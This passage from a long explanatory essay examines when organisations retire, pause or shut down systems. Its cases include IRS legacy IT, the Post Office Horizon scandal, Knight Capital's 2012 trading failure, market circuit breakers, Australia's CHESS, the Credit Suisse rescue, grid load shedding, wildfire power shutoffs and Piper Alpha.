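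A manager who is short of money or staff can pause a replacement without any taxpayer noticing that week, but pausing the old system would soon delay refunds. The old system therefore gets money and staff first, and it becomes harder to maintain with each year the replacement is delayed. Escalation of commitment is a poor explanation for this, because the $2 billion was spent on replacing the old system, and that spending did not prevent the replacement from being paused.

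Retiring an old system can also require more work on it. *Intensifying to Cease*, a 2019 article by Mehrizi and co-authors, describes this paradox. The IRS has had to study its old programs closely, test replacements against them and keep them available as a fallback, while also updating them for new tax laws. An organisation that cuts spending on a system because it will soon retire it may therefore make the retirement harder.

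An agency can also build a new system and keep running the old ones. The IRS began work in 2015 on a single system for managing taxpayers' cases and had spent $634 million on it by September 2024. A year later, TIGTA's *Although Enterprise Case Management Modernization Has Begun, No Legacy Systems Have Been Decommissioned* (2025) reported that the IRS had not retired any of the old systems. However, the IRS's own account of fiscal year 2025 lists one retired product, Entellitrak.

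### When staying is the cheaper choice

In a 2011 study of why organisations drop information systems, Furneaux and Wade weighed pressures for change against sources of inertia. Managers have reason to drop a system that lacks needed functions or is losing technical support. They have reason to keep it because of the money invested in it and its links to other systems and routines. The stopping rule counts the links but not the investment, which is a sunk cost.

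Keeping an old system can be cheaper than replacing it, even when only future costs are counted. The Department of Veterans Affairs told GAO that modernising some systems may cost more than maintaining them. The IRS's Business Master File costs $332 million a year to run. The IRS first estimated that modernising it would cost $549 million, but an independent assessment in 2024 put the figure at $1.25 billion, nearly four years of running costs. The new system will also cost money to run. Savings are uncertain too. Nextgov's *The Technology Modernization Fund has saved little* (2026) reported that of six completed projects meant to save money under a federal modernisation fund, only two had met their savings targets or were on track to. Officials blamed the higher than expected cost of moving systems, among other things.

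A replacement can also fail. The Department of Veterans Affairs tried three times between 2001 and 2018 to replace its health records system, and paused a fourth attempt in 2023 after clinicians reported problems, according to GAO's *Federal Efforts to Update Old IT are Years Behind Schedule* (2025). The Federal Aviation Administration's attempt to replace the voice systems used by air traffic controllers failed in 2018, and the agency expects its next attempt to last until 2035. When the Department of Education launched a new student aid application in 2023, errors affected about 30% of forms.

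One of the worst switches to a new system was at the British bank TSB, which was still using the computer systems of Lloyds, its former parent. In April 2018 it moved about five million customers to a new platform, most of them over a single weekend. The customers' data arrived intact, but the platform failed, and many people could not use their accounts. TSB did not return to normal until December. It paid £32.7 million in compensation, and regulators fined it £48.65 million. The law firm Slaughter and May, which reviewed the failure for the bank, criticised the decision to move nearly everyone at once and found that TSB had tested the platform's performance in only one of its two data centres.

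A manager who has read about TSB has good reason to fear switching systems. However, better testing and a move in stages would have reduced the risk, and TSB did eventually move off Lloyds's systems. The case supports a slow replacement like the IRS's more than it supports keeping an old system forever. Australia's stock exchange also had trouble replacing its old system for settling share trades.

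Old systems fail too. In June 2015, a hardware fault at the State Department halted visa processing for 13 days and left a backlog of 650,000 visas. Decision-makers may give this risk too little weight because they are more likely to be blamed for ordering a bad replacement than for the breakdown of a system they inherited.

### Horizon and the people it harmed

Technical difficulty does not explain what happened with Horizon, the accounting system that the British Post Office introduced in 1999. Many branches belong to self-employed sub-postmasters, who run them under contract. When Horizon recorded more cash than a branch held, the Post Office usually made the sub-postmaster pay the difference. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 sub-postmasters in cases that relied on Horizon's figures, and the Post Office itself prosecuted about 700 of them.

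Sub-postmasters had complained about the figures since the early 2000s. The magazine *Computer Weekly* reported their cases in 2009, and investigators hired by the Post Office described defects in 2013. The Post Office kept defending Horizon until a High Court judge ruled in 2019 that faults had caused shortfalls in branch accounts. In 2025 the public inquiry found that some Post Office employees had known, or should have known, that the early version could make errors.

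Switching Horizon off in 2009 would have disrupted more than 11,000 branches, many of which handled pensions and benefits. But most of the harm came from how the Post Office used Horizon's figures. It could have kept the tills running without prosecuting people or demanding repayment on Horizon's evidence alone. This would have cost the Post Office money and embarrassed it, but would not have affected customers, so the branches' dependence on Horizon cannot excuse the delay. Much like the director in the benefits example, the Post Office controlled the decision while sub-postmasters suffered nearly all the harm. Admitting the faults would also have cast doubt on its past prosecutions.

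The Post Office kept using Horizon after the scandal. In 2019 the judge found the version then in use much more robust than the early one, which weakens the case for an emergency shutdown, though sub-postmasters still had good reason to distrust it. The Post Office tried to build a replacement, but the expected cost rose from about £180 million to £1.1 billion, and it later decided to buy software instead. In late 2024 it was seeking to keep Horizon until 2030, three decades after the rollout.

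### Does AI make it cheaper to leave?

The IRS paused its modernisation in 2025 partly because of AI. A senior official called it a "strategic pause" to reconsider the work in light of the new technology, according to Reuters' *US IRS pauses modernization investments to evaluate AI technology* (2025). That May, employees of the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, told congressional staff they were excited about using AI on old systems. But two members of Congress wrote in *Letter From Gwen S. Moore and Suzan K. DelBene* that the AI system could do the task reliably only half the time. AI models have become much better at programming since then, so that figure is a poor guide to what they can do now.

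The IRS plans to use AI to modernise the Integrated Data Retrieval System. Automated tools will first map the existing code and its dependencies, and AI will then convert the programs from COBOL, a business programming language introduced in 1959, into Java. The new screens will closely resemble the old ones, so that tens of thousands of employees need little retraining, and engineers will reuse existing tests to check the results. This could reduce several parts of the switching cost, but in 2025 the IRS still had no estimate of the full cost and needed $72 million just for planning, prototypes and investigation.

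Translating the code is also only part of the work. Much of the difficulty in the master file project came from matching the old output, running both systems together and finding a safe time to switch. AI can help engineers find and fix defects sooner, and the IRS has already used it to improve the performance of some of the new Java code. But the IRS would still have to schedule the switch around the filing season and decide how much evidence it needs before trusting a new program with refunds.

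AI may weaken one of the strongest reasons to replace old systems, which is that the people who understand them are retiring. Faulkender argued that AI can now program in the old languages, so "we actually don't need to update code that actually works". He said the IRS had shifted its attention to connecting its systems so that staff could see all of a taxpayer's information at once. That would help taxpayers sooner than a full replacement, but it would also make more services depend on the old programs.

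## Why are markets easy to pause and hard to take apart?

Stock exchanges close every evening and every weekend, so their users already know how to manage without trading for a while. Adding a few minutes to a closure does little harm. It is much harder to do without the systems behind an exchange, which record who owns which shares and make sure buyers pay and sellers deliver. Large banks are harder still to stop, because closing one can frighten customers of other banks.

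### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012, one of its programs bought and sold shares by mistake for about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US securities regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), traces the failure to code that Knight had stopped using in 2003.

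Knight's router, SMARS, took a customer's order and sent smaller orders to the exchanges until it had bought or sold enough shares. An old feature, Power Peg, used a counter to determine when to stop. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005, its programmers moved the counter to another part of the software without checking whether Power Peg still worked. In July 2012, they prepared SMARS for a new trading scheme at the New York Stock Exchange and reused the flag that had once activated Power Peg. They meant to delete the old code, but a technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

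At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system began sending e-mails that named SMARS and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". Staff received 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

When the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which had no working counter, so it kept sending orders after it had filled the customers' requests. From 212 customer orders, Knight made 4 million trades, an average of nearly 1,500 a second. Senior staff soon saw a large position building in an account that held unmatched trades. The account had a limit of $2 million, but no automatic control enforced the limit, and the monitoring screen did not show it. Several systems fed the account, so staff could not quickly tell where the shares were coming from. The monitoring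 program also could not keep up with the number of trades.

Engineers looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Orders arriving at those servers then activated Power Peg there too. By the time Knight stopped the orders, at about 10:15, it had accidentally bought $3.5 billion of shares and sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

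Knight could have disconnected its router, SMARS, at any point during the incident. The SEC found that the firm had no procedures for halting SMARS when it misbehaved, and no guidance for its technology staff on when to disconnect a faulty system. The SEC's order does not report what individual managers were thinking, but staff seem to have tried to diagnose the problem before stopping anything.

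Dependency is a poor explanation for the delay, because customers could have sent their orders through other brokers. Suppose that disconnecting the router for the morning would have cost Knight $5 million in lost business. The fault cost about $10 million a minute on average, so a shutdown five minutes after the opening could still have averted roughly $400 million. The stopping threshold, meaning the probability of such a fault above which a shutdown was worthwhile, was then a little over 1%. The growing position alone was enough evidence to put the probability above that.

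Knight already used pre-authorised triggers elsewhere, in a trading group where certain strategies shut down automatically when they breached their profit-and-loss limits. The firm also had a warning in October 2011, when a trading desk used test data by mistake and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed the system involved but did not ask whether its other systems could send mistaken orders.

### Do firms have a working kill switch?

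An American rule against such failures, SEC Rule 15c3-5, was already in force. The SEC adopted it in 2010, and brokers had to comply with most of it from July 2011. It requires automatic controls that block any order that would take the firm past a preset financial limit or that looks like an error or a duplicate. A broker must review these controls every year, and its chief executive must certify them.

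Knight's compliance department had reviewed the firm's controls and concluded that they satisfied the rule. But it had mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without examining what would happen if SMARS itself malfunctioned. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the SEC's first under the rule (SEC, 2013). By then Knight's parent company had merged with another trading firm, GETCO.

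European rules explicitly require firms that trade by algorithm to have a kill switch that can immediately cancel unexecuted orders, according to the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys. The requirement is in Article 12 of RTS 6, a technical standard under the EU's financial markets law, MiFID II. Britain kept a version of the standard after leaving the EU. The switch cannot undo completed trades. At Knight, cancelling the waiting orders would have helped only if the firm had also blocked new ones, and it would still have had to sell whatever it had already bought. A kill switch therefore needs to work early, which favours automatic limits over a button that somebody has to decide to press.

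The *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), examined ten firms that trade with their own money. It found that all ten had adequate controls on orders before they reached the market. In many firms, an order that breached a limit could not leave the firm's servers, the protection Knight lacked. Firms had also improved their self-assessments since a similar review in 2018.

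The weaknesses were mostly in organisation. Some firms had not clearly recorded who was responsible for a control, and some inventories of trading programs did not list who could operate each program. Some compliance staff knew too little about the programs to challenge the traders. The FCA required formal assurances of improvement from two of the ten firms, according to its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025). The review reported no separate results for kill switches, so it is better evidence that firms can block a bad order than that they would stop a whole trading program in time.

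### Pausing everyone at once

A market-wide circuit breaker stops trading on every American stock exchange when the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies, falls far enough below the previous day's close. China introduced a similar scheme in January 2016 with much tighter limits, based on its CSI 300 index.

| Scheme | Fall that pauses trading for 15 minutes | Fall that closes the market for the day |
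|---|---|---|
| United States, since 2013 | 7%, and again at 13% | 20% |
| China, January 2016 | 5% | 7% |

American exchanges adopted circuit breakers after the crash of October 1987, when the Dow Jones average lost almost 23% in one day. Under the present rules, trading pauses when the S&P 500 falls 7%, and again at 13%, unless the fall comes after 3:25 p.m., when the market is about to close anyway. The 7% limit stopped trading on four days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. The index fell 12% on 16 March but never reached the 13% limit.

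People accept these halts partly because most trades can wait 15 minutes. Investors keep their shares, and earlier trades still settle on time. All the exchanges stop together, so none of them loses business to a rival by obeying the rule. No official has to decide whether a fall in prices is justified, or take the blame for stopping the market on a hunch. The rules also set the restart time, so traders don't have to worry that a pause will turn into a long closure.

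Whether halts calm a market is less certain. Traders who expect one may hurry to sell before it begins, which economists call the magnet effect. On 4 January 2016, the first day of China's trading-halt scheme, prices fell by 5% and trading paused. Within minutes of the restart, the fall had reached 7% and the market closed for the day. Three days later, it closed less than half an hour after opening, and regulators suspended the scheme that evening. Chinese shares were falling for other reasons too, but the 5% and 7% limits were so close together that a trader who waited out the pause risked being unable to sell that day.

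Longer closures do more damage because people can't keep putting off their payments until trading resumes. Hong Kong's exchange shut for the rest of the week after the 1987 crash, and its main index fell by a third on the day trading resumed. During the closure, investors who owed money on futures contracts could not sell shares to raise cash, and the futures market needed a rescue.

### The system that settles Australia's trades

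After two investors agree on a trade, somebody has to exchange the shares for the money. In Australia, the stock exchange company ASX does this through CHESS, the Clearing House Electronic Subregister System, which dates from about 1994. *Inquiry into ASX Group* (Whitfield, Holman and Debelle, 2026) describes how it works. Every business day, CHESS adds up what each broker has bought and sold. A broker that has bought 1,000 shares in a company and sold 900 receives only the remaining 100, and makes or receives a single net payment for all its trades. CHESS then transfers the shares and the money together, usually two business days after the trade.

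If ASX stopped trading, investors could still use Cboe, a rival exchange that handled 18.5% of Australian share trading in the last quarter of 2025. But ASX also clears and settles Cboe's trades through CHESS, so stopping CHESS would hold up trades on both exchanges. When heavy trading strained the settlement system in March 2020, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) ordered firms to trade less to protect it.

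ASX began a project to replace CHESS in 2016–17. It chose distributed ledger technology, a family of shared databases that includes blockchain, and planned to launch the new system in April 2023. By December 2021, the project was behind schedule and ASX had given it the highest internal risk rating, but in February 2022 ASX told investors that the project was "progressing well". The Federal Court fined ASX A$20.5 million for this statement in July 2026, according to Australasian Lawyer's *Federal Court penalises Australian share market operator over misleading statement* (2026). ASX admitted that it had no reasonable basis for the claim, and ASIC did not allege that ASX had misled people deliberately.

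ASX paused its project to replace CHESS in November 2022 and wrote off A$245–255 million before tax, according to techpartner.news' *ASX hit with $20.5 million penalty*. It later cancelled that version and, in November 2023, announced a new design in two stages. The first, which covers clearing, went live on 20 April 2026. The second, which will replace settlement and the ownership records, is expected in 2029, according to ASIC's market newsletter *MIU* (2026). CHESS will then be about 35 years old. As at the American tax agency, managers could stop the replacement but had to keep the old system running. The write-off is also evidence against a simple sunk-cost explanation, since ASX abandoned the project despite the money it had already spent.

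Whitfield and colleagues blame years of underinvestment. ASX paid out 95% of its profits as dividends over five years, and for much longer it had spent a smaller share of its revenue on operations than comparable exchanges abroad. In November 2022, an internal assessment of 46 critical systems and pieces of infrastructure rated almost 40% of them as riskier than the board was willing to accept. The panel acknowledged that differences in size and services make foreign comparisons inconclusive, and that ASX did not have unusually many outages. But Australian investors have few alternatives when ASX has an outage. ASX now has to replace several old systems at once, which makes it easier to miss a connection between them, and brokers must change their own software to match.

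The danger of waiting became clear on Friday 20 December 2024, when an error stopped the daily settlement. ASX had one core engineering team on the problem, and the investigation stopped for four hours on Saturday while the team rested. Engineers found the cause on Sunday morning with help from an overseas specialist who had worked on the original system in the 1990s. ASX settled two days' trades together on Monday. The delay had put some brokers under pressure for cash and kept some companies from completing plans to raise capital.

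So even settlement can stop for a weekend, although this was the first time ASX had postponed a whole day's batch. About six months after its review of the failure, ASX set 3:30 p.m. as the time to decide whether to postpone settlement if a fault threatens to delay it. Staff can now choose a pause then instead of working on a repair into the evening, but this does not bring the retirement of CHESS any closer. Finance can retire something in very wide use, as it did with the interest-rate benchmark LIBOR, if users have an alternative, but Australian brokers will not have one until 2029.

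The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Assessment of ASX Clearing and Settlement Facilities* (2026) raised the rating of the two companies that run CHESS from "not observed" to "partly observed" on its operational risk standard. The bank credited better staffing and contingency plans for CHESS, but warned that ASX still fell short in several important areas. The Straits Times' *Australia’s ASX says ‘turning point’ reached after trading outages* (2026) reports that ASX's chair spoke in October 2026 of an "important turning point". The exchange must hold an extra A$150 million in capital.

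### Credit Suisse and the unused plan

After the 2008 financial crisis, governments wanted a way to deal with a failing bank without closing it overnight or paying its debts with public money. They called the process resolution. Its main tool for the largest banks is a bail-in, which makes investors absorb the losses. Suppose a bank has $5 billion of shareholders' money and $10 billion of bonds that the authorities can write down, and it loses $8 billion. The shareholders lose everything and the bondholders lose $3 billion. The remaining $7 billion of bonds becomes new shares, and the bank reopens with its former bondholders as owners. The managers usually lose their jobs too, but customers keep using their accounts and the bank's other services.

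Credit Suisse, a global Swiss bank, was the most serious test of this plan. Customers withdrew up to 15 billion Swiss francs a day in October 2022, according to *2023 Bank Failures* (2023), a review by the Financial Stability Board, the international body that coordinates financial regulators. The Swiss regulator, FINMA, had already begun working with foreign authorities to prepare for the bank's possible failure. It valued the bank twice and drafted the legal documents. A second run began on 15 March 2023, after Silicon Valley Bank had failed in the United States.

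By Sunday 19 March, the bail-in was ready. It would have wiped out the shareholders, turned all the bail-in bonds into shares and brought in new management. The bank would have reopened on Monday with core capital of about 44% of its risk-weighted assets, which is exceptionally high. The central bank would have provided a 100-billion-franc liquidity facility.

The Swiss authorities instead arranged for UBS, the country's largest bank, to buy Credit Suisse. Credit Suisse shareholders received UBS shares worth 3 billion francs, while holders of a riskier class of its bonds lost about 16 billion. The government agreed to cover up to 9 billion francs of losses on certain assets after UBS absorbed the first 5 billion, and the central bank offered large new loans. An emergency decree removed the shareholders' right to vote on the merger.

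Officials argued that the takeover of Credit Suisse had the best chance of restoring confidence and would give customers and markets immediate certainty. They feared that forcing losses on bondholders could spread the panic, days after several American banks had failed. Finance minister Karin Keller-Sutter was also unwilling to make Switzerland the first country to try closing a global bank, according to BusinessLIVE's *Switzerland was right to back Credit Suisse rescue plan, report notes* (2023).

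A Swiss expert group interviewed foreign authorities and private institutions, and most of them considered the risk of a financial crisis considerably less serious than the central bank and finance ministry did. Nobody can settle the disagreement, because the bail-in never took place. The takeover did stabilise the bank, and the public did not have to pay for the guarantee, which UBS gave up in August 2023.

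The Financial Stability Board concluded that the bail-in had been a workable alternative and that the case supported the international framework. Foreign authorities had said they were ready to help carry out the bail-in. But the board designed that framework, and it described unfinished work in its own review. SEC staff saw legal problems with converting American investors' bonds into shares. Switzerland still needed emergency legislation for the public loan guarantee, and planners had not prepared to sell the bank as part of a resolution. The board also acknowledged that the case raised the question of why the authorities had not chosen resolution.

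The plan was still useful because it meant the authorities did not have to accept a deal at any price. FINMA said it would have imposed the bail-in that Sunday if the two banks had not agreed. American authorities did put Silicon Valley Bank and two other regional banks through resolution that spring, though they protected even the uninsured depositors at two of them to keep the panic from spreading. The Swiss case therefore does not prove that authorities will never use resolution.

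The case shows why "too big to fail" is a problem of credible commitment. Before a crisis, a government wants investors to expect losses, so that they avoid reckless banks or charge them higher interest. Once the crisis comes, it may prefer to spare them. Suppose a bail-in, which imposes losses on investors, has a 10% chance of causing a panic that would cost $100 billion. A rescue would cost $3 billion now and encourage risky lending that costs another $12 billion over later decades. The bail-in is cheaper, at an expected $10 billion against $15 billion. But a minister who has until Monday morning to decide and thinks only about the present crisis will compare $10 billion with $3 billion and choose the rescue.

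Investors who foresee this choice will lend to large banks too cheaply, which helps those banks grow and makes the next rescue more likely. The 13 large investors the board interviewed said the market had expected a bail-in of Credit Suisse, so the threat of one had been fairly credible. The takeover gave investors a reason to doubt such a threat next time.

A government cannot easily make its threat to let banks fail more credible by giving up its power to rescue them, because a later government can change any law against rescues. Switzerland rewrote its rules over a weekend. The United States, by contrast, could order satellites that were unable to degrade civilian GPS signals. UBS's takeover of Credit Suisse has, however, removed one alternative to a bail-in, because no other Swiss bank would be big enough to take over UBS if it failed. The government would then probably have to choose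 between a bail-in and nationalisation. The Financial Stability Board warned that repeated takeovers make large banks larger, and that the largest may find no buyer.

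## When do energy operators cut supply, and when do they hesitate?

Grid operators sometimes cut power to part of a city on purpose to keep it on for everyone else, which they call load shedding. Utilities have written procedures for it and have used it on millions of people at once, but operators have also failed to use it when a small cut could have prevented a huge blackout.

### Why a grid has to drop some of its customers

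Power stations have to generate electricity at almost the moment customers use it, because grids can store only a little. In North America the current alternates at a frequency of 60 hertz, or 60 cycles a second, and all the generators on a grid turn in step with it. When customers draw more power than the generators produce, the generators slow down and the frequency falls. Running too slowly can damage the blades of the turbine that drives a generator, so protective equipment disconnects the generator. The remaining generators then have to supply the same customers, and the frequency falls further. Disconnecting some customers brings demand back in line with supply.

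Power lines can also fail from overload. Electricity spreads over every available path, so when one line fails, the others immediately pick up its share. A line that carries too much power heats up, stretches and may sag into a tree. Suppose three lines each bring 80 megawatts (MW) into a city and can each safely carry 100. If one fails, the other two carry 120 each, and operators can bring both back within their limits by cutting 40 MW of the city's demand. If they wait and a second line fails, they have to cut 140 MW. If they wait again and the last line fails, the city loses all 240.

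Engineers call a chain of such failures a cascade. Once a large cascade starts, it moves too fast for anyone to stop by hand, so operators have to disconnect customers while they are still unsure whether one is coming.

### The 1,500 megawatts that nobody cut in Ohio

On 14 August 2003, a cascade of failures that began in northern Ohio left an estimated 50 million people in the United States and Canada without power. It interrupted 61,800 MW of demand, and some American customers waited two days for power to return, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Interim Report* (2003). The task force's final report, *August 14th Blackout*, concluded that operators could have averted the blackout by cutting off 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron before a line called Sammis-Star failed at 4:06 p.m. In the investigators' model, this would have reduced the load on Sammis-Star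 from 120% of its rating to 101%. The Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout* quoted Allison Silverstein, an adviser to the chairman of the federal energy regulator, as saying that the failure would then have been "a local Ohio problem".

The cut would have been about 2.4% of the demand that the blackout interrupted. If every lost megawatt does the same harm and the cut was certain to prevent a cascade, it was worth making once the chance of a cascade exceeded 2.4%. However, it would have disconnected only customers of the local utility, FirstEnergy, while most of the people it would have spared lived elsewhere.

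FirstEnergy's control room operators had the authority and written procedures to order the cut, but for most of the afternoon they did not know they had a reason to. Their alarm software failed shortly after 2:14 p.m., and nothing warned them that it had. Computer support staff knew the servers were failing but did not tell the control room. Three major lines then touched trees and failed, at 3:05, 3:32 and 3:41. Neighbouring utilities and power stations phoned to report trouble, but the operators had no alarms and assumed the problem was on somebody else's system. At 3:46 the operator of a nuclear plant called for the third time and warned, "We ain't going to be here much longer".

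By then the shift supervisor had told his manager that they seemed to be losing the system, so ignorance only partly explains the last 20 minutes. FirstEnergy never declared an emergency. Its plans for disconnecting customers mainly assumed a shortage of generation, which leaves time to send staff out to switch areas off in turn. It could disconnect only a few areas remotely. Its operators had never practised for a major disturbance on a simulator, and the amount they needed to cut was growing as more lines failed.

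The Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO), which coordinated reliability across 37 separately controlled areas, including FirstEnergy's, might also have stepped in. But FirstEnergy had not signed the agreement that would have given MISO clear authority over it, and MISO could not monitor FirstEnergy's lines well. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force thought MISO should have told FirstEnergy to make its system safe anyway.

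The task force also recommended protecting operators from lawsuits and retaliation when they cut power under approved guidelines, because they might otherwise hesitate. It cited no evidence that fear of being sued influenced anyone in Ohio that day. But an operator who prevents a blackout by cutting power will have disconnected hundreds of thousands of people, with no blackout to show that the cut was necessary.

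### Triggers that ask nobody

Grids also have relays that automatically disconnect blocks of customers when the frequency falls too low. These disconnections are authorised in advance, like the trading pauses that circuit breakers trigger in stock markets.

The relays around Cleveland worked in 2003, disconnecting about 1,750 MW of demand between 4:10:39 and 4:10:50 p.m. A smaller cut five minutes earlier would have prevented the blackout, but this one was no longer enough because Cleveland had lost most of its connections to the rest of the grid and nearby power stations were shutting down.

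The relays acted late because they measured frequency. Generators across the eastern half of the continent share one frequency, and it stayed close to 60 hertz until the grid began to break apart. The early signs in Ohio were overloaded lines and low voltage, and FirstEnergy had no automatic system to disconnect customers when the voltage fell. An automatic trigger can remove human hesitation only for the dangers its designers thought to measure.

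On 14 August, automatic relays designed to disconnect short-circuited lines disconnected lines that were only overloaded, because the heavy flows and low voltage resembled a short circuit. This pushed the power onto other lines. The task force found that these relays had not caused the blackout but had made it spread faster and further. More than 508 generating units had shut down by 4:13.

### Texas makes the cut

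In February 2021, a severe winter storm froze power stations and gas equipment across Texas. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, began ordering blackouts in the early hours of 15 February. At the peak it had disconnected 20,000 MW of demand, more than 13 times the cut that Ohio had needed. *Final Report February 2021 Freeze Underscores Winterization Recommendations* (2021), from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), calls this the largest manually controlled load shedding in American history. More than 4.5 million people lost power.

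ERCOT's operators had advantages that FirstEnergy's lacked. They could see the frequency falling, which left little doubt about the danger, and they directly controlled a grid covering most of the state, so they did not have to persuade 37 other control rooms. They also had very little time. According to Coleman's *2021 Cold Weather*, a presentation for the body that sets American grid standards, the frequency fell to 59.3 hertz. Automatic disconnection begins at that level in Texas. The frequency stayed below 59.4 hertz for more than four minutes, and after nine, generators there could also have disconnected themselves. Officials feared that restarting the grid after a complete collapse would take weeks.

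The order saved the grid, but ERCOT's instructions to keep customers disconnected remained in force for 70.5 hours. Utilities normally rotate such blackouts so that each area loses power only briefly, but these cuts were so deep that many utilities had few other areas to switch off instead. Many homes stayed dark and cold for days. More than 200 people died because of the storm, according to FOX Weather's *Texas blackouts caused by frozen power generators, gas facilities*. That figure does not separate out deaths caused by the blackouts.

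The blackouts also reduced the supply of electricity they were meant to protect. Many Texan power stations burn gas, and the wells and processing plants that supply it need electricity. The blackouts shut some of these facilities down, which ERCOT had not expected, according to MMUA's *Final Report Released on February Electric Grid Outages*, a summary by an association of Minnesota utilities. Investigators could not work out how much generation was lost this way, because many gas facilities had never been identified as critical. Operators cannot judge the harm of switching off a circuit if they do not know what depends on it. A list of gas facilities, drawn up in advance, would have made the same order less harmful.

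### Cutting power before there is a fire

When a storm threatens to bring down power lines in dry country, a utility can switch the lines off first so that they can't start a fire. Utilities in California and some other states use weather stations to monitor the wind and switch off the lines most likely to fall (Connecticut Public, 2023). They warn customers in advance so that people with electrical medical equipment can prepare. Unlike the operators in Texas, these utilities black out customers to prevent a fire that probably wouldn't start even if the power stayed on.

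California's largest utility, PG&E, had such a program before its worst fire. In November 2018 it warned customers around the town of Paradise of a possible shutoff but did not go ahead, because it judged that the weather did not meet its criteria. One of its transmission lines then started a fire that killed 85 people. The program did not cover lines of that voltage at the time, so a shutoff under its rules would have left this line on.

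The fire drove PG&E into bankruptcy. In terms of the stopping rule, liability made the company bear far more of the harm from a fire, which lowered its threshold for cutting power. Its 2019 guidelines for shutoffs included sustained winds above about 25 miles an hour, gusts above about 45 and humidity below about 20%, though staff also considered how dry the vegetation was. A single shutoff that October left more than 700,000 homes and businesses without power. Food spoiled, schools closed, and people who relied on medical devices at home had to find power elsewhere. PG&E's website crashed as customers checked whether they would be affected. State regulators later imposed a $106 million penalty for its handling of that autumn's shutoffs, so PG&E could now lose money by cutting power badly as well as by leaving it on.

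Hawaiian Electric had no shutoff program when fire destroyed the town of Lahaina, on Maui, on 8 August 2023. Forecasters had warned of dangerous winds four days earlier, and the company took some lesser precautions, according to the Press Herald. The fire killed 102 people and destroyed more than 2,200 structures.

Hawaiian Electric's chief executive, Shelee Kimura, told Congress that the company had studied California's approach to shutoffs and rejected it because its planners thought the risk in Hawaii was different (Civil Beat, *The Power Was Out Before The Fires Started*, 2023). Kimura had earlier called shutoffs "controversial" and cited the needs of medically vulnerable people. Firefighters in Lahaina would also need the town's water pumps, which ran on electricity. These dangers were real, but a utility can reduce them with warnings, backup generators and a plan for the pumps. Michael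 Wara, an energy law expert at Stanford, told NPR Illinois (2023) that shutoff programs require a lot of coordination but cost little compared with stronger poles and lines.

A rough calculation shows why such programs are both worthwhile and unpopular. Suppose that a day without power in West Maui would have cost customers $20 million, and that the fire did $4 billion of harm, the size of the later legal settlement. A shutoff certain to prevent the fire would then be justified if the chance of fire was above 0.5%. But if the chance was exactly 0.5% each time the utility cut power, about 199 out of 200 shutoffs would prevent nothing. Customers would experience all of these blackouts, and many would conclude that the utility was too cautious.

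Lahaina also shows how early the decision to cut power had to come. Part of the town lost power before dawn, and Hawaiian Electric switched a line back on to restore some customers. The line failed again at 6:39 a.m., around the time a fire started, and the company left it off. Fire investigators later concluded that this fire rekindled in the afternoon and burned down the town. Leaving the line off after the first outage might have prevented the fire, but cutting power at midday, when the danger was more obvious, would have been too late. Civil Beat's *HECO Kept The Power Flowing In Lahaina Even As Poles Toppled* (2023) reports that some 29 energised poles also fell across roads in West Maui that day, hindering the evacuation.

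Hawaiian Electric has since come to support shutoffs and agreed to pay half of the $4 billion settlement, as Maui Now reported. Its own shutoff program began on 1 July 2024. The medical and practical objections remained after the fire, but the company had learned how large the harm could be and that it would have to pay for much of it.

### Waiting for an order while Piper Alpha burned

Piper Alpha was an oil and gas platform in the North Sea, at the centre of a network of platforms joined by pipelines. It exploded at about 10 p.m. on 6 July 1988, and 167 people died. Two connected platforms, Claymore and Tartan, kept producing oil while it burned, and pressure in the shared pipelines helped feed the fire.

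The managers on the other platforms knew that something was wrong on Piper Alpha but not how serious it was, according to the American Institute of Chemical Engineers' *Piper Alpha case history*. They assumed that somebody would tell them to shut down if necessary. But the explosion had disrupted Piper Alpha's communications, so the platform best placed to warn them could not. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, found that the managers on Claymore and Tartan were ill-prepared for an emergency on a platform connected to their own (FABIG, *The Public Inquiry into the Piper Alpha Disaster*).

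An earlier stop would have helped only partly. The platform's gas pipelines ruptured one after another, at about 10:20, 10:50 and 11:20 p.m., according to the Loss Prevention Bulletin. Consultants had warned in 1986 that these pipelines would take hours to depressurise, so the other managers could not have emptied them in time, though they could have stopped adding oil. Valves on the seabed might have isolated the gas, but Piper Alpha's managers had rejected them as impractical, according to The Chemical Engineer's *Lord Cullen Piper Alpha investigator*.

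Occidental, the operating company, had also passed up an earlier chance to stop. It usually shut the platform down for three to six weeks in summer to test its safety valves. Rae, a speaker at a National Academies workshop, said that in 1988 the company tested them with the platform running because demand for oil and the income from it were too high to consider a shutdown. The leak that caused the explosion came from a pipe where workers had removed one of these valves.

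A standing rule to stop production whenever a connected platform caught fire or could not be reached could have dealt with the managers' uncertainty. They would not have needed to know how bad the fire was, or to wait for an order from people who could no longer give one.

### When the owner wants to close and the government refuses

An American company that wants to close a power station usually has to notify the regional grid operator first. The operator's engineers model the grid without the station to see whether lines would overload or voltages would fall too low. If so, and nothing else can solve the problem in time, the operator can offer a must-run contract, which pays the owner to keep the station available until a new line or another source of power is ready. Customers cover the cost. Brandon Shores, a coal plant near Baltimore, is staying open past its planned 2025 closure under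 such an arrangement while utilities build new transmission lines.

The J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan did not need a must-run contract. Its owner, Consumers Energy, spent several years arranging replacements, and MISO and the state's regulator approved the closure. According to the D.C. Circuit's *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* (2026), both found that the new sources would be reliable and cheaper and would more than replace the lost generation. Shortly before the plant was due to close in May 2025, the US Energy Department ordered it to keep running.

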